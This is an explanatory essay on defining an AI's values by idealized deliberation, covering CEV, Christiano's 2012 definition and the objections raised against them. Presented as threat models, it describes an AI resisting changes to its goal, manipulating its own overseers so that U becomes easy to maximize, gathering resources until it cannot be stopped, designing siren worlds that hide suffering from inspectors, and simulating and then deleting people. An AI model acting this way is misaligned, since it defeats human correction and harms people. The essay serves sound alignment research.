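# Objections to Defining AI Values by Idealized Deliberation

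## What it means to define an AI's values by idealized deliberation

Idealized deliberation is a hypothetical process in which people reflect on what they want with far more time, information and help than they really have. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have proposed using it to define an AI's goal. The designers would describe the process instead of listing what is good, and the AI would pursue whatever conclusion the process would reach. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, proposed a version for all of humanity in 2004. In 2012, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, wrote out a version that starts from a single person and is precise enough for critics to dispute its details. Critics have objected that nobody could run the process, that an AI might act badly on a goal it cannot compute,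 that running the process might create people who can be harmed, and that the definition or the reflection could go wrong.

### Why not write the values down?

These proposals respond to the worry that a self-improving AI could become too powerful for humans to stop and have goals that differ from ours. Muehlhauser and Helm say the result could be disastrous. The obvious remedy is to give the AI the right goals, but nobody has a list of them.

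In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued against giving an AI a list of moral principles by imagining that what humans want is a sum of 245 components. He said that human psychology doesn't really work this way. Programmers who give an AI ten principles would transfer, at best, rough copies of ten components. The errors in those copies would be bad, but the absence of the other 235 components would be much worse. Such an AI might take away people's liberty to keep them from harm, because liberty was not on the list. Rewarding an AI for some visible sign of success has the same weakness. In his example, an AI that learns to make humans smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

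Even a complete list of our values would reflect only what we value now. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on a site about AI alignment, uses the example of Ancient Greeks instructing a superintelligence. They would have told it to promote personal virtues, including perhaps a glorious death in battle. Yudkowsky used a more recent example, racial segregation on American buses, which was within living memory when he wrote. He expected that some normal practice of the present would horrify later generations too, and his candidates included keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. With an AI, the mistake could become permanent, because an AI that maximizes a fixed goal has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal. After the change, it would produce less of what it now maximizes.

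Much practical alignment work avoids lists by learning from people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of a method based on a preference-based view of alignment. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. But a system trained this way learns what people prefer today, and it is far from obvious that this is the right target. Dale and Saad point out in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that humanity includes sociopaths and sadists.

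Idealization is meant to help with both problems, and everyone uses it to some degree. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. In a second example, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. Fred's real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky did not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. Working out Fred's volition is much harder in this case, because it requires knowing Fred's mind better than he does.

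### Two names for the idea

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal to do this for everybody at once: the AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer, where those wishes agree. The extrapolation also covers people's wish to be better than they are, and the influence they would have on one another as they "had grown up farther together". Agreement here is not a majority vote. A strong and settled preference among 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60 percent, and preventing something takes less agreement than steering humanity into one particular future. If people's wishes turned out too chaotic to predict, the AI should not guess: it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down. Yudkowsky meant CEV as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure whose purpose is to find out what procedure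 humanity would want in its place. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he called setting up such an AI's values "an extremely meta operation". He never supplied the procedure itself. The 2004 essay has the AI take in knowledge of Fred's brain and then do "something complicated", and out comes Fred's volition. (By his own note, the essay went out of date within two days.)

Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the wider approach of specifying an AI's values by describing how to find out what is good. The EA Forum entry *Indirect normativity* gives the example of referring to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions, and points readers to chapter 13 of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano 2012) had already credited Bostrom with the term. Philosophers used similar ideas to define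 "good" long before anyone wanted to apply them to AI. Arbital names as forebears the ideal advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, which explain a person's good by what a better-informed version of that person would want or advise. It also names John Rawls and Nelson Goodman's reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their particular judgments until the two fit. Unlike those theories, an AI's goal must eventually specify the advisor in code.

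### Christiano's 2012 definition

Christiano wrote most of his definition while visiting the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. He announced it in a short post on the forum LessWrong, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, and gave a practical reason for writing it. He thought philosophical insight would be welcome before anyone defines what an AI should value, but that if catastrophe threatens, it makes sense to work on avoiding death and leave the philosophy to "someone on a more relaxed schedule". In his definition, this is the deliberator, a simulated person whose reflection the definition refers to.

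The definition begins with a real person in a sealed room. Experimenters record the person's inputs and outputs. Readers who discussed the proposal with Christiano understood the data to also include brain scans.

The model of the person is then defined as the simplest program that fits the record, where "simplest" means shortest. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) had discussed attempts to specify humans with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. The definition needs a rule like this because infinitely many programs fit any finite record. One of them stores the record as a table and produces gibberish afterwards, but it has to grow with every new entry, while a program that captures how the person thinks does not. The hope is that, with a long enough record, the shortest program that fits will also behave like the person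 in new situations. A model that gets the brain slightly wrong will soon make predictions that don't match the record, so it won't qualify.

Christiano's definition is meant to pick out a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that person would. Researchers have also been interested in emulation because emulated people could do a great deal of thinking in a short time. *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* mentions moral psychology and philosophy among the subjects they might work on. The definition needs a mathematical description that singles out an emulation, but it does not require anyone to build one. In the same way, "the smallest prime number above a trillion" singles out a number before anyone has looked for it.

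Next, the definition places the model in a hypothetical environment with an idealized computer of unlimited power. Christiano thought this part would be easy to make precise, using either the standard mathematical description of a Turing machine or a formal specification of the programming language Python running with unlimited memory. The deliberator has no contact with the outside world, and in particular none with the AI whose goal is being defined.

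One reader pictured the deliberator as a prisoner growing resentful over a hundred years in a box with a moral question. Christiano replied that the deliberator has an unlimited computer and would probably start by using it to make an extremely pleasant place to work. Early on, the deliberator would also create companions, who could be copies of the deliberator, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. This community could build whatever tools it found useful and take as long as it liked. Another reader worried that the definition would go out of date as real humans changed themselves. Christiano answered that the original person only starts the process, and that the computer may eventually run many exotic simulations, including simulations of the kinds of minds that humans become.

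At the end, the deliberator outputs a single number, U, and the AI tries to make U as large as possible. This confused several readers, because a utility function usually takes a description of a world and returns a score for it. Christiano's U is the output of one particular computation with no input, so its value is already mathematically fixed. This raises the question of how anything the AI does could make U larger.

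The deliberators can use their computer to simulate the AI, and perhaps the world around it. (One way to find that world among all the possible ones would be the universal prior, a probability distribution over all computable explanations of some data that gives shorter programs more weight.) They see what the simulated AI does and output a high number if they approve. The real AI and the simulated one run the same program, so the deliberators will see the simulated AI make the same decisions as the real one. In that sense the AI has some control over U. Christiano hoped that this would let the deliberators direct the AI in detail. For instance, they could output high numbers only if the AI replaces itself with a different sort of agent, which would make his definition a starting procedure, much as CEV was.

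### Acting on a number that nobody has computed

The AI does not know U, so it has to work with expected utility, the average of the values that U might have, weighted by how probable each one is. For an action $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] = \sum_u P(U = u \mid a)\, u$$

where $P(U = u \mid a)$ is the probability the AI gives to U having the value $u$, supposing that it takes action $a$. The AI chooses the action with the highest total. Suppose U lies between 0 and 1, and one plan has a 90 percent chance of making it 0.8 and a 10 percent chance of making it 0. The expected utility of that plan is 0.72, so the AI prefers it to a plan that gives 0.6 for certain.

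The phrase "supposing that it takes action $a$" hides some hard philosophy about what it means to suppose an action, and about which possible worlds the probabilities should cover. In a later essay, *Indirect decision theory*, on Arbital, Christiano suggested leaving those questions to the idealized reflection as well, by having it judge the AI's possible actions directly instead of whole worlds. (His later approval-directed agents, which take the action they expect an overseer would rate highest after thinking about it, also judge actions.)

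Readers of the 2012 definition most often miss that nobody has to run the deliberation it describes. One LessWrong commenter compared the plan to fighting global warming by first building a city on the moon where people could work on the problem. Another replied that an AI can follow the utility function a program would output without running the program, as long as it can reason about the likely output. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, wrote out the mathematics of a related proposal, which builds a goal from the answers a person would have given to different questions. Readers of such plans often object that no AI could do all the simulating, and later supporters of formal goals have answered in the same way as the second commenter. *The formal goal is a pointer* argues that the designers need only point firmly at human values, and that a sufficiently capable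 AI will form a good model of those values anyway.

The AI's uncertainty about U is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a fact that mathematics already fixes but that would take too much computation to work out. For example, the digit of pi in the $10^{100}$th decimal place is not random, but someone who cannot calculate it can sensibly give each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth, and accept or refuse bets on that basis. With U, the AI should be able to do better than assigning equal probabilities. Christiano gives the example of torture. People suspect that torturing humans would be bad according to U, and they reached that view without simulating anybody. An AI that can do any reasoning humans can do would suspect the same, and would avoid torturing humans.

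Christiano did not think the definition was "an adequate solution to the AI control problem", and he told LessWrong readers that they would not want to run an AI with these values. But to his knowledge, it was the first precise specification of a goal that is "not terrible", meaning that an AI could pursue it without caveats or restrictions and the consequences would not obviously be terrible. The smiling-humans goal fails to meet even this low standard. He also valued the definition's precision because it lets people state their objections concretely.

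Those objections bear on two separate questions, whether an AI can use a goal like this when it has only a description of a computation far too large to run, and whether the result would be good if it can. Christiano hoped that an AI as smart as we are could work out roughly what is going on in the definition, as we can. He added that this assumes the process works, and works for the reasons people think it does. Either part could fail alone. An AI might predict the deliberator perfectly and carry out their wishes even though they had lost their judgment along the way, or the deliberator might reach wise conclusions that the AI cannot guess when it has to act.

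## Can the deliberation be computed, and would computing it create people?

Christiano's definition gives the deliberator a computer of unlimited power, so the deliberation can include work that no physical machine could do. Suppose the deliberator wants the best possible book on ethics and decides to check every possible file of one gigabyte, which is more than enough room for a book. A gigabyte is 8 billion bits, and each bit has two possible values, so the number of files is

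$$2^{8 \times 10^9} \approx 10^{2.4 \times 10^9}$$

or a one followed by about 2.4 billion zeros. The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. If every atom checked a billion billion billion files a second, for a billion times the present age of the universe, together they would get through about $10^{134}$ files. That takes 134 off an exponent of 2.4 billion.

Better hardware won't close a gap like that, and the definition allows the deliberator to do far more than search through files. The gap also means that nobody can test the definition by running it. The article *unbounded analysis* defends research that assumes unlimited computing power, arguing that people who couldn't solve a problem even with that much power are confused about what the problem is. But it warns that some errors are more likely to go uncaught when nobody can run the code. A programmer who made a mistake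 in Christiano's definition would never see a strange value of U that prompted them to look for the bug.

### Acting without the answer

The AI is supposed to reason about U without running the deliberation. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, thought this was worth exploring. But if exact predictions are infeasible, the AI must make approximate ones, and she thought it would be hard to say what counts as a valid approximation without specifying the goal in some other way. A prediction could match nearly all of the deliberators' conclusions but miss the most important one.

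Christiano replied that he also assumed exact prediction was infeasible. His AI would maximize the expected value of U given its uncertainty, and he thought this already captured the right notion of approximation. An error then matters to the extent that it changes which action looks best.

For example, suppose that an AI can turn the future into world A, B or C, and that it can't undo its choice. U will be 1 if the AI builds the world that the deliberation favours and 0 if it builds another. The AI gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2. Building A now has an expected value of 0.5. The AI could instead keep all three options open while it learns more about what the deliberation would favour. If the delay costs 10 percent of the value of whatever it builds, and it always finds the right answer, then waiting has an expected value of

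$$0.9 \times (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.9$$

So the AI waits, although nobody gave it a rule about being careful.

If the AI cannot learn about U, A is still its best guess after the delay, and waiting is worth only $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. The AI does better to build A immediately, with an even chance of getting the future permanently wrong. If studying the question gives the AI a probability $q$ of ending up with the right world, waiting is worth $0.9q$, which beats building A when $q$ is above 5/9, or about 56 percent. A modest improvement on its first guess is therefore enough when the delay loses 10 percent of the value, but if the delay lost 40 percent, $q$ would have to exceed 83 percent.

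(Learning isn't the only possible reason for caution. If the AI knew of a compromise world that scored 0.7 whatever the deliberation favoured, it would build that one in preference to A. But it would have to know a fair amount about U to know that.)

Christiano acknowledged the dependence in his Arbital essay on indirect decision theory. He expected an AI that is uncertain about our idealized judgment to "behave sensibly in light of its uncertainty". But he added that a successful AI must be able to reason about expected utilities, and that redefining the utility doesn't remove this algorithmic problem. In the LessWrong discussion of the 2012 definition, he suggested that the AI might learn about U by watching or asking people.

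Keeping options open also means gathering resources. Energy, materials and protection from interference are useful to an AI whichever of three worlds it may later have to build, and it can use more computers to study U in the meantime. One LessWrong commenter worried that the AI might "eat the universe" if it needed that much computing power to work out the program's output. If U is right, the AI eventually uses these resources well. But if a flaw in the definition makes U favour something terrible, the patient AI is more dangerous than a hasty one with few resources, because nobody can stop it by the time it acts. People watching it wait would have trouble telling whether U was flawed.

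### Can an AI reason about a goal this abstract?

The example assumed that the AI had sensible probabilities for A, B and C. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong's discussions of decision theory, doubted that a real AI would, because it might be able to gain power and still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition of utility. An AI can practise making money or breaking into computers because it soon finds out whether a plan worked, but it gets no such feedback on its estimates of U. It could therefore become very good at acquiring resources and still have little idea what to do with them.

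Kosoy suspected that the obstacle was fundamental. She argued that people's intuitions about which mathematical statements are true come from experience with proofs, and are therefore reliable only for statements that have a short proof or refutation. She also knew of no structure in Christiano's simulation that would let a predictor work out the result using less computation than running it would take.

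Christiano partly agreed. He thought an optimal predictor for such a goal was almost certainly out of reach, and that no obvious way of training on examples would work either, so he was pessimistic about abstract goals of this kind. But he was less pessimistic than Kosoy, because humans manage to pursue abstract goals. A person could try to maximize the output of a very long reflection "to the best of their abilities", and he thought this would be good enough. The AI would need to be close to optimal only on shorter-term problems such as gathering resources, where he expected it to do well.

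This does little to answer Dai, who was worried about an AI that does well at exactly those problems. An AI's best efforts to work out U could still be poor. By 2021 Christiano described the objection as a basic concern with the 2012 definition, and credited Dai with raising it at the time. He also mentioned a more minor concern, that the definition relies on hypothetical humans very unlike real ones, who might reach bad or at least different conclusions. His newer definition of utility used questions that he expected a power-seeking AI to find easy.

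Even learning from real people may not work, because what they say is evidence about U only if the AI can connect those people to the simulated person in a mathematical definition. In 2012, Christiano called this the "sketchy part". The AI would have to draw conclusions about mathematics from observing the world, by assuming that its surroundings are a sample from the universal prior. He said he had doubts about whether that would work.

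### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory doesn't help with this kind of uncertainty, because it leaves no room for doubt about logical facts. Let $\phi$ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If $\phi$ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies it, meaning that "1 + 1 = 2" can't be true while $\phi$ is false. The laws of probability then require at least as much confidence in $\phi$ as in "1 + 1 = 2", even from someone who has never calculated the digit.

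Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, proposed what they called a partial solution, using an imaginary stock market. Each mathematical sentence is a share that pays \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The price of the share on day $n$, written $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$, is the reasoner's probability for the sentence on that day. A slow process proves theorems in the background. The reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. ("Efficient" here means that a computer can work out each day's trades in polynomial time, so that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.)

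For example, suppose the reasoner keeps selling shares in "the $n$th digit of pi is a 7" for 5 cents, for larger and larger $n$. About a tenth of these sentences are true, so a trader can keep buying forever and make 5 cents a share on average. A logical inductor's prices must therefore settle near 10 cents, unless there is some efficient way to predict the digits. If $\phi$ and "it is false that $\phi$ is false" have different prices, a trader can also profit from the difference without knowing what $\phi$ is about.

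The paper also gives an algorithm that meets this standard. On day $n$, it combines a growing collection of traders into one trader and searches for prices at which that trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars. Since $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 1$, the trader's total gains never exceed a dollar.

This is encouraging for Christiano's proposal in some respects. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to claims about the output of a long computation before the computation finishes, and it learns many patterns in such outputs well before it could check them. This gives a rigorous account of what it would mean to have reasonable beliefs about U without running the deliberation. Eight years later, *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) still called the work the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty.

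But an AI that has to act on U needs good probabilities by a particular date, and logical induction doesn't guarantee them. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't choose which questions to work on. Its good properties hold either in the limit or asymptotically, with poor bounds on how long they take to appear. The paper also proves that changing a reasoner's probabilities on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether it is a logical inductor. A logical inductor could therefore put the probability that the deliberation favours A at 99 percent for its first trillion days without any justification.

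AI systems can now settle famous problems in mathematics. In September 2026, Live Science reported that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-standing question about the equations of fluid flow, and that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. This makes it harder to maintain one version of Dai's objection, that an AI able to seize power would be unable to understand the 2012 definition merely because the definition is abstract mathematics.

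Predicting how the deliberation ends is harder to check than proving a theorem. A computer can check a proof, so a system can make many attempts and keep one that passes. If the deliberation favours A, writing out every step of the computation would prove it, but that proof would be as long as the deliberation. Christiano told Kosoy that short proofs probably wouldn't meaningfully constrain the behaviour of such a process. An AI would have to forecast what particular people would come to think, with no proof checker to correct it. Researchers could test its one-month forecasts by letting real people reflect for a month, but they couldn't test its forecasts for the millionth year this way.

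### Would predicting the deliberators create people?

One obvious way for an AI to learn about U is to simulate the deliberators for a while and see what they do. Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, used the term "mind crime" for wrongs that an AI commits against minds inside its own computations. An AI might, for example, simulate huge numbers of conscious people to study human psychology and delete them when it has finished. The argument that Christiano's definition leads to mind crime needs three premises:

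1. A faithful simulation of a person matters morally.
2. The deliberation involves many such people, for very long times.
3. An AI cannot evaluate U without simulating these people faithfully.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, help support the claim that faithful simulations of people matter morally. They imagine Emma, a whole brain emulation that a company builds from scans of thousands of volunteers. By the time the company releases her, she is conscious and at least as capable as a normal adult. They consider it a "non-starter" to say that the company's treatment of her raises no moral problem. That seems right, but the example assumes that she is conscious and that future science strongly supports this. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires a living brain can still reject the premise, but would need to be very confident, because even a small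 chance that simulated people can suffer is serious when there are billions of them.

Bradley and Saad describe ten ways in which the company wrongs Emma, and the deliberators would escape some of them. The company rewrites Emma's beliefs and punishes unwanted thoughts to align her, but nobody does this to the deliberators. They are also hardly disenfranchised, since they decide what the AI will value, and Christiano expected them to make their surroundings extremely pleasant. But they are cut off from the outside world, and they exist because someone else wanted a question answered. The original person could agree to this beforehand, and the simulated copy would remember agreeing. However, the deliberator might recruit companions from simulations of worlds like Earth. Those people would not have agreed to anything, and a realistic simulation of Earth would include its wars and diseases.

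The definition includes the numbers and the very long times, so the second premise is true of the deliberation as Christiano describes it. Emma's testing takes about 10 billion subjective years, and a deliberation could last far longer. But describing a computation doesn't create anybody, at least on the ordinary view that people have to exist somewhere before anyone can harm them. The AI also can't run the full deliberation, which is too large to compute in the universe, so the worst version of the mind-crime worry can't happen.

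The AI could still run parts of the deliberation. It might simulate the deliberator's first month, delete the result, and start again with a different opening argument to see how much the conclusions change. In the example with three worlds, learning about U raised the expected value from 0.5 to 0.9, so the AI would have a strong motive to run such simulations if they were the best way to learn about U. Bradley and Saad argue that when the company routinely deletes copies of Emma, it plausibly destroys many distinct persons. Even if the company could make up for Emma's suffering by giving her plenty of pleasure within one life, they argue, pleasure in one life wouldn't make up for suffering in another, just as a generous gift to a stranger doesn't make up for a theft. On that view, creating a happy community of deliberators in one simulation would not make up for deleting others after a month.

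The claim that evaluating U requires faithful simulation is the weakest of the three. Christiano's torture example counts against it, since people suspect, without simulating anyone, that U would rule out torture. One participant in the discussion with Kosoy said that most of his own behaviour seemed approximately predictable from a model far simpler than his full brain.

Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, thought that shallow models might predict what someone says after a minute of thinking but would fail as the thinking got longer. To predict what the same person says after two weeks on a hard problem, a predictor would have to work out which thoughts are worth having, and by then it would plan at least as competently as the person does. She allowed that it might reach the same answer through quite different intermediate steps. A whole brain emulation, as Bradley and Saad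 define it, mirrors the causal structure of a brain to some chosen level of detail. A predictor that reaches someone's conclusions through different steps therefore isn't an emulation of that person, although it might have morally important experiences of its own.

Yudkowsky had proposed a safeguard in a 2008 post, *Nonperson Predicates*. Before running a model, an AI would apply a test that clears the model only if it is definitely not a person. The test may reject any number of harmless models as long as it never clears a person, so its designers don't need a complete theory of consciousness. A test that rejects every model would meet that condition, but it is hard to write one that also clears models good enough to be useful.

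Useless models are also dangerous if the AI is pursuing U. Taylor thought that a very accurate predictor of humans would be safe but that a moderately accurate one might not be, because it could be excellent at making plans but mediocre at working out what people's plans are for. In the example with three worlds, suppose faithful simulation would always identify the right world, but the models that pass the test do so only 70 percent of the time. Waiting is then worth 0.63, and the AI still waits. If they are right only 55 percent of the time, waiting is worth 0.495, and the AI builds A immediately. A strict enough test would therefore protect simulated people but expose everyone else to an AI that acts on its first guess.

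The AI might decide on its own not to simulate people. If it suspects that torture is bad according to U, it should suspect the same about mistreating simulated people, and count that against running the simulations. But it would need this suspicion before it ran the simulations to learn about U, and the suspicion would have to be strong enough to outweigh what it hoped to learn. Asking living people is a safer way to start, since they can refuse to answer and nobody has to simulate them. However, they can report only what they think now, or what they think after as much reflection as they have time for.

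## How the definition or the deliberation could go wrong

Even if an AI could work out U exactly without harming anyone, the result could still be terrible. The definition might refer to something other than the person in the sealed room, or that person's reflection might end badly.

### The shortest program might not be a person

In 2011, before he published his definition, Christiano warned that the shortest program that fits a record of someone's behaviour may not be a model of that person. If the universe runs on short, deterministic laws, the shortest program may instead describe the entire universe and specify where in it to find the record.

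In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu lists four programs that would all predict what someone types next. One simulates the person and their immediate surroundings, another the whole Earth, and another the universe from its beginning. The last simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants are simulating ours. Under this prior, only length counts against a program, so it doesn't matter how long a universe takes to simulate. Xu thinks the universe may well have a shorter description than the Earth because it started out simpler, although finding one person's typing inside it would take a lot of extra description.

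The definition needs a model of the person alone, because it has to move them from the room where they were recorded to a setting with an unlimited computer. A simulated universe could fit the record perfectly without providing such a model. If run past the end of the record, it might output whatever the recording equipment picked up after the experimenters opened the door and everyone went home.

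In 2016, Christiano argued that intelligent beings inside some programs could manipulate predictions made with the universal prior. This prior gives a program that is $\ell$ bits long a weight proportional to $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Some very short programs describe simple universes, and life would probably evolve in some of these. The inhabitants could discover that their physics is simple and infer that their universe has a noticeable weight in the prior. If they also cared about what happens in other universes, they could run simulations to find out where people use the prior to make important decisions, and arrange some feature of their own universe to spell out correct predictions for those people. At the crucial moment, they would switch to predictions that serve their own ends.

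In the 2012 definition, such a program would match everything the person did in the sealed room. Afterwards, the inhabitants of the other universe would decide what the deliberator thinks. Christiano mentioned a related danger in 2012, saying that an AI that takes its surroundings to be a sample from the universal prior might conclude that it lives in a simulation run by someone with "perverse motives".

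Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then cheats need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly, because nobody has to write the cheating into it. The program contains only the physics and starting state of a universe, and the cheating comes from beings who evolve there. He guesses that about 16 bytes could specify the Game of Life (a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules), a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a rule for reading the output.

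The honest program is also at a disadvantage, because it must include directions to one particular person, and most of the places it could point to interest nobody. The inhabitants can ignore those places. Xu guesses that they would care about only one universe in a million to a billion, and about one decision in a thousand. Concentrating on those would multiply their weight there by $10^9$ to $10^{12}$, which makes up for 30 to 40 bits of extra program length.

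In the discussion of *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Michael Cohen objected that the inhabitants can't observe which features of their universe the program reads out. In his example, there are 80 instructions that might each write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That leaves $3^{80}$ (about $10^{38}$) possibilities, and the inhabitants have no evidence about which is real. Christiano replied that they could write their message in many places at once. He also thought the honest program needs a complicated reading rule of its own, since no simple rule picks out the signal from one particular camera.

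The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different doubt. No computer can calculate the universal prior, so the inhabitants could not simulate anyone who uses it. Although they could influence the prior, they could not reason about it well enough to benefit. People might use a practical substitute, which the inhabitants could reason about. But the substitute would probably favour fast programs, and a program that has to simulate a universe before it predicts anything is extremely slow, so the inhabitants could not influence the substitute. One reader replied that the inhabitants could reason about the prior without simulating its users, just as an expert on a government panel can guess how the government will weigh its advisers without building a second government.

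Given nostalgebraist's point about speed, a working AI may well be safe from this problem in practice, but a definition is less safe because it can refer to the shortest program, however slow it is.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth explains why he came to take the argument more seriously. He used to think that if ideal prediction gives a good chance that we live in someone's simulation, then we should believe that too, and there is no attack to worry about. But the universal prior doesn't include the assumption that the predictor is a computer inside the universe, so under that prior the data could come from the middle of a star. Data from a decision-maker on an inhabited planet are therefore surprising, and a hypothesis about beings who target decision-makers removes some of the surprise. Wyeth still sees many obstacles. The other universe would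 need simple physics, life that evolves fairly early, and inhabitants who have huge computers and care a great deal about influencing other universes. If he had to guess, he would say that the prior isn't malign "in practice".

Designers could penalize programs for running time as well as length. This would count against simulated universes, but a heavy penalty might also favour a quick, crude imitation of the person over an accurate one. In 2011, Christiano thought that changes to the measure of simplicity might solve individual problems he had found, but he didn't see a general solution.

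### Influence on the deliberators

Even if the definition picks out the right person, the AI might influence what that person concludes. The deliberators judge a simulated AI that acts just as the real one does, so if the real AI would give a persuasive speech, they hear the same speech. Wei Dai worried that the AI could use this influence to make the deliberators settle on a U that is easy to maximize. On further thought, he considered this problem a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

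Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, replied that the deliberation should take no input and output its result blindly. People often discuss keeping an AI in a box so that it can't manipulate anyone outside, but here the people deliberating are in the box and have to keep the AI out. Nesov thought they should avoid running the AI for the same reason they should avoid running any other dangerous AI.

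This protection creates a problem if the deliberators never consider what the AI does, because U is then the same number whatever the AI does, and the AI has no reason to prefer one action to another. They could avoid this by outputting a rule for scoring outcomes instead of a number. Christiano expected them to start considering the AI's actions once they were powerful enough, because that is how they control it. The scheme then depends on the deliberators correctly judging when they are ready.

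In 2013, a LessWrong contributor reported a further objection, which combined Christiano's proposal with blackmail by distant agents. The contributor withheld the details because of the forum's rules, but said that Christiano agreed the objection was serious. Yudkowsky replied that blackmail threatens many kinds of AI, with or without an indirect goal, until someone works out how an AI can reliably refuse it.

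### Searching for something that looks good

The deliberators could also mislead themselves. A deliberator who checks every possible one-gigabyte file for the best book on ethics will find some wise books, but will also find books that could convince almost any reader of almost anything. These may well seem better than the wise ones.

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, described this problem in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, and named Christiano's proposal as the inspiration. He imagines an evil AI that can only design future worlds for people to inspect and approve. It would design a "siren world" that seems irresistible but hides terrible suffering where the inspectors won't look. It could do this because a whole world is far more complicated than any tests they could apply to it.

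The AI in this story only helps to show that siren worlds are possible. If they are, a search through all possible worlds will find them without anyone's help. Armstrong concedes that good worlds may outnumber siren worlds, since concealing suffering takes extra machinery. But he expects the highest-ranked worlds to be what he calls marketing worlds, which are extremely good at impressing an inspector and may have no other merits. They would outrank good worlds because people in a good world don't spend all their time demonstrating how happy they are.

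The danger grows with the number of worlds searched. Suppose one world in a trillion is a marketing world, and marketing worlds always outscore good ones. A random sample of 33 million worlds has about one chance in 30,000 of containing one. A sample of a billion billion would contain about a million, and one of those would almost certainly score highest.

Armstrong therefore suggests searching less. People could take the first world that they find acceptable. Or they could consider only the results of 25 real yes-or-no decisions, which gives $2^{25}$ worlds, or about 33 million. These worlds depend on decisions that people think are important, so some of them should be decent. (The method fails if one of the decisions is to turn on an AI that itself tries to impress the inspectors.)

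Christiano's deliberators could adopt such limits, but only if they saw the need for them. In the discussion of *Why we need a theory of human values*, Armstrong argued that a process can't define human values if we can already describe how it could fail. If the deliberators ended up endorsing something monstrous, we would say that the process had broken down, not that human values were monstrous.

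Another participant replied that the deliberators can study the same failures. They could run part of the deliberation in quarantine and observe it from outside, so they could prevent any failure that we can anticipate. Armstrong called this an "almost fully general counterargument", because one could respond to any problem by leaving it to wiser versions of ourselves. He had thought of some of these problems himself and didn't trust other idealized people to think of them, or to do so before altering themselves. Including many more people would help but also make harmful social pressure more likely.

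A third participant suggested that the designers only need to make sure the deliberators start with some critical set of considerations, from which they could work out the rest, and Armstrong agreed. This seems to address siren worlds well, since the person could read about them before entering the sealed room, but it works less well against any failure that begins by damaging the deliberators' ability to notice it.

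### The order of the arguments

Deliberators who avoid all of these traps may still reach different conclusions depending on what they happen to hear first. Suppose Ana wants to know whether a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than a small, very happy one. If she first hears a proof, from plausible premises, that the huge population is better, she becomes suspicious of intuitions about large numbers, and may then discount a vivid description that makes the huge population seem plainly worse. If she hears the description first, she becomes suspicious of clever proofs and may discount the proof instead.

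Ana starts with odds of 1 to 1. Suppose that whichever argument she hears first shifts her odds by a factor of 4, and that the other, which she now partly distrusts, shifts them by a factor of only 2. Her final odds in favour of the huge population are

$$1 \times 4 \times \tfrac12 = 2 \quad \text{(proof first)} \qquad\qquad 1 \times \tfrac14 \times 2 = \tfrac12 \quad \text{(description first)}$$

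So she ends up either two-thirds confident that the huge population is better or two-thirds confident that it isn't. The order matters because the first argument affects how she weighs the second. More time might not help, because she would judge each new argument by the standards she picked up early on.

A commenter called Marcello raised this problem for CEV in 2008. He saw no reason to expect people's extrapolated wishes to be coherent when even their mood could affect which arguments they came to trust. Yudkowsky answered that the AI should act only where it finds coherence. Christiano's 2012 definition has no such safeguard, because it refers to one deliberation from one starting point. Nobody could tell from the resulting number whether the same person would have produced a different number if they had slept better.

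There may be no correct way of reflecting. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has long been sympathetic to the view that what is valuable for you is what an idealized version of you would value, but he doubts that it can provide an authoritative standard. Programmers who write "maximize paperclips" into a robot's goal slot can make the robot smarter and check that the goal stays the same. Humans have no such slot, only a jumble of beliefs, habits and desires. On this view, their values are simply whatever the idealization produces, so there is nothing to check the result against.

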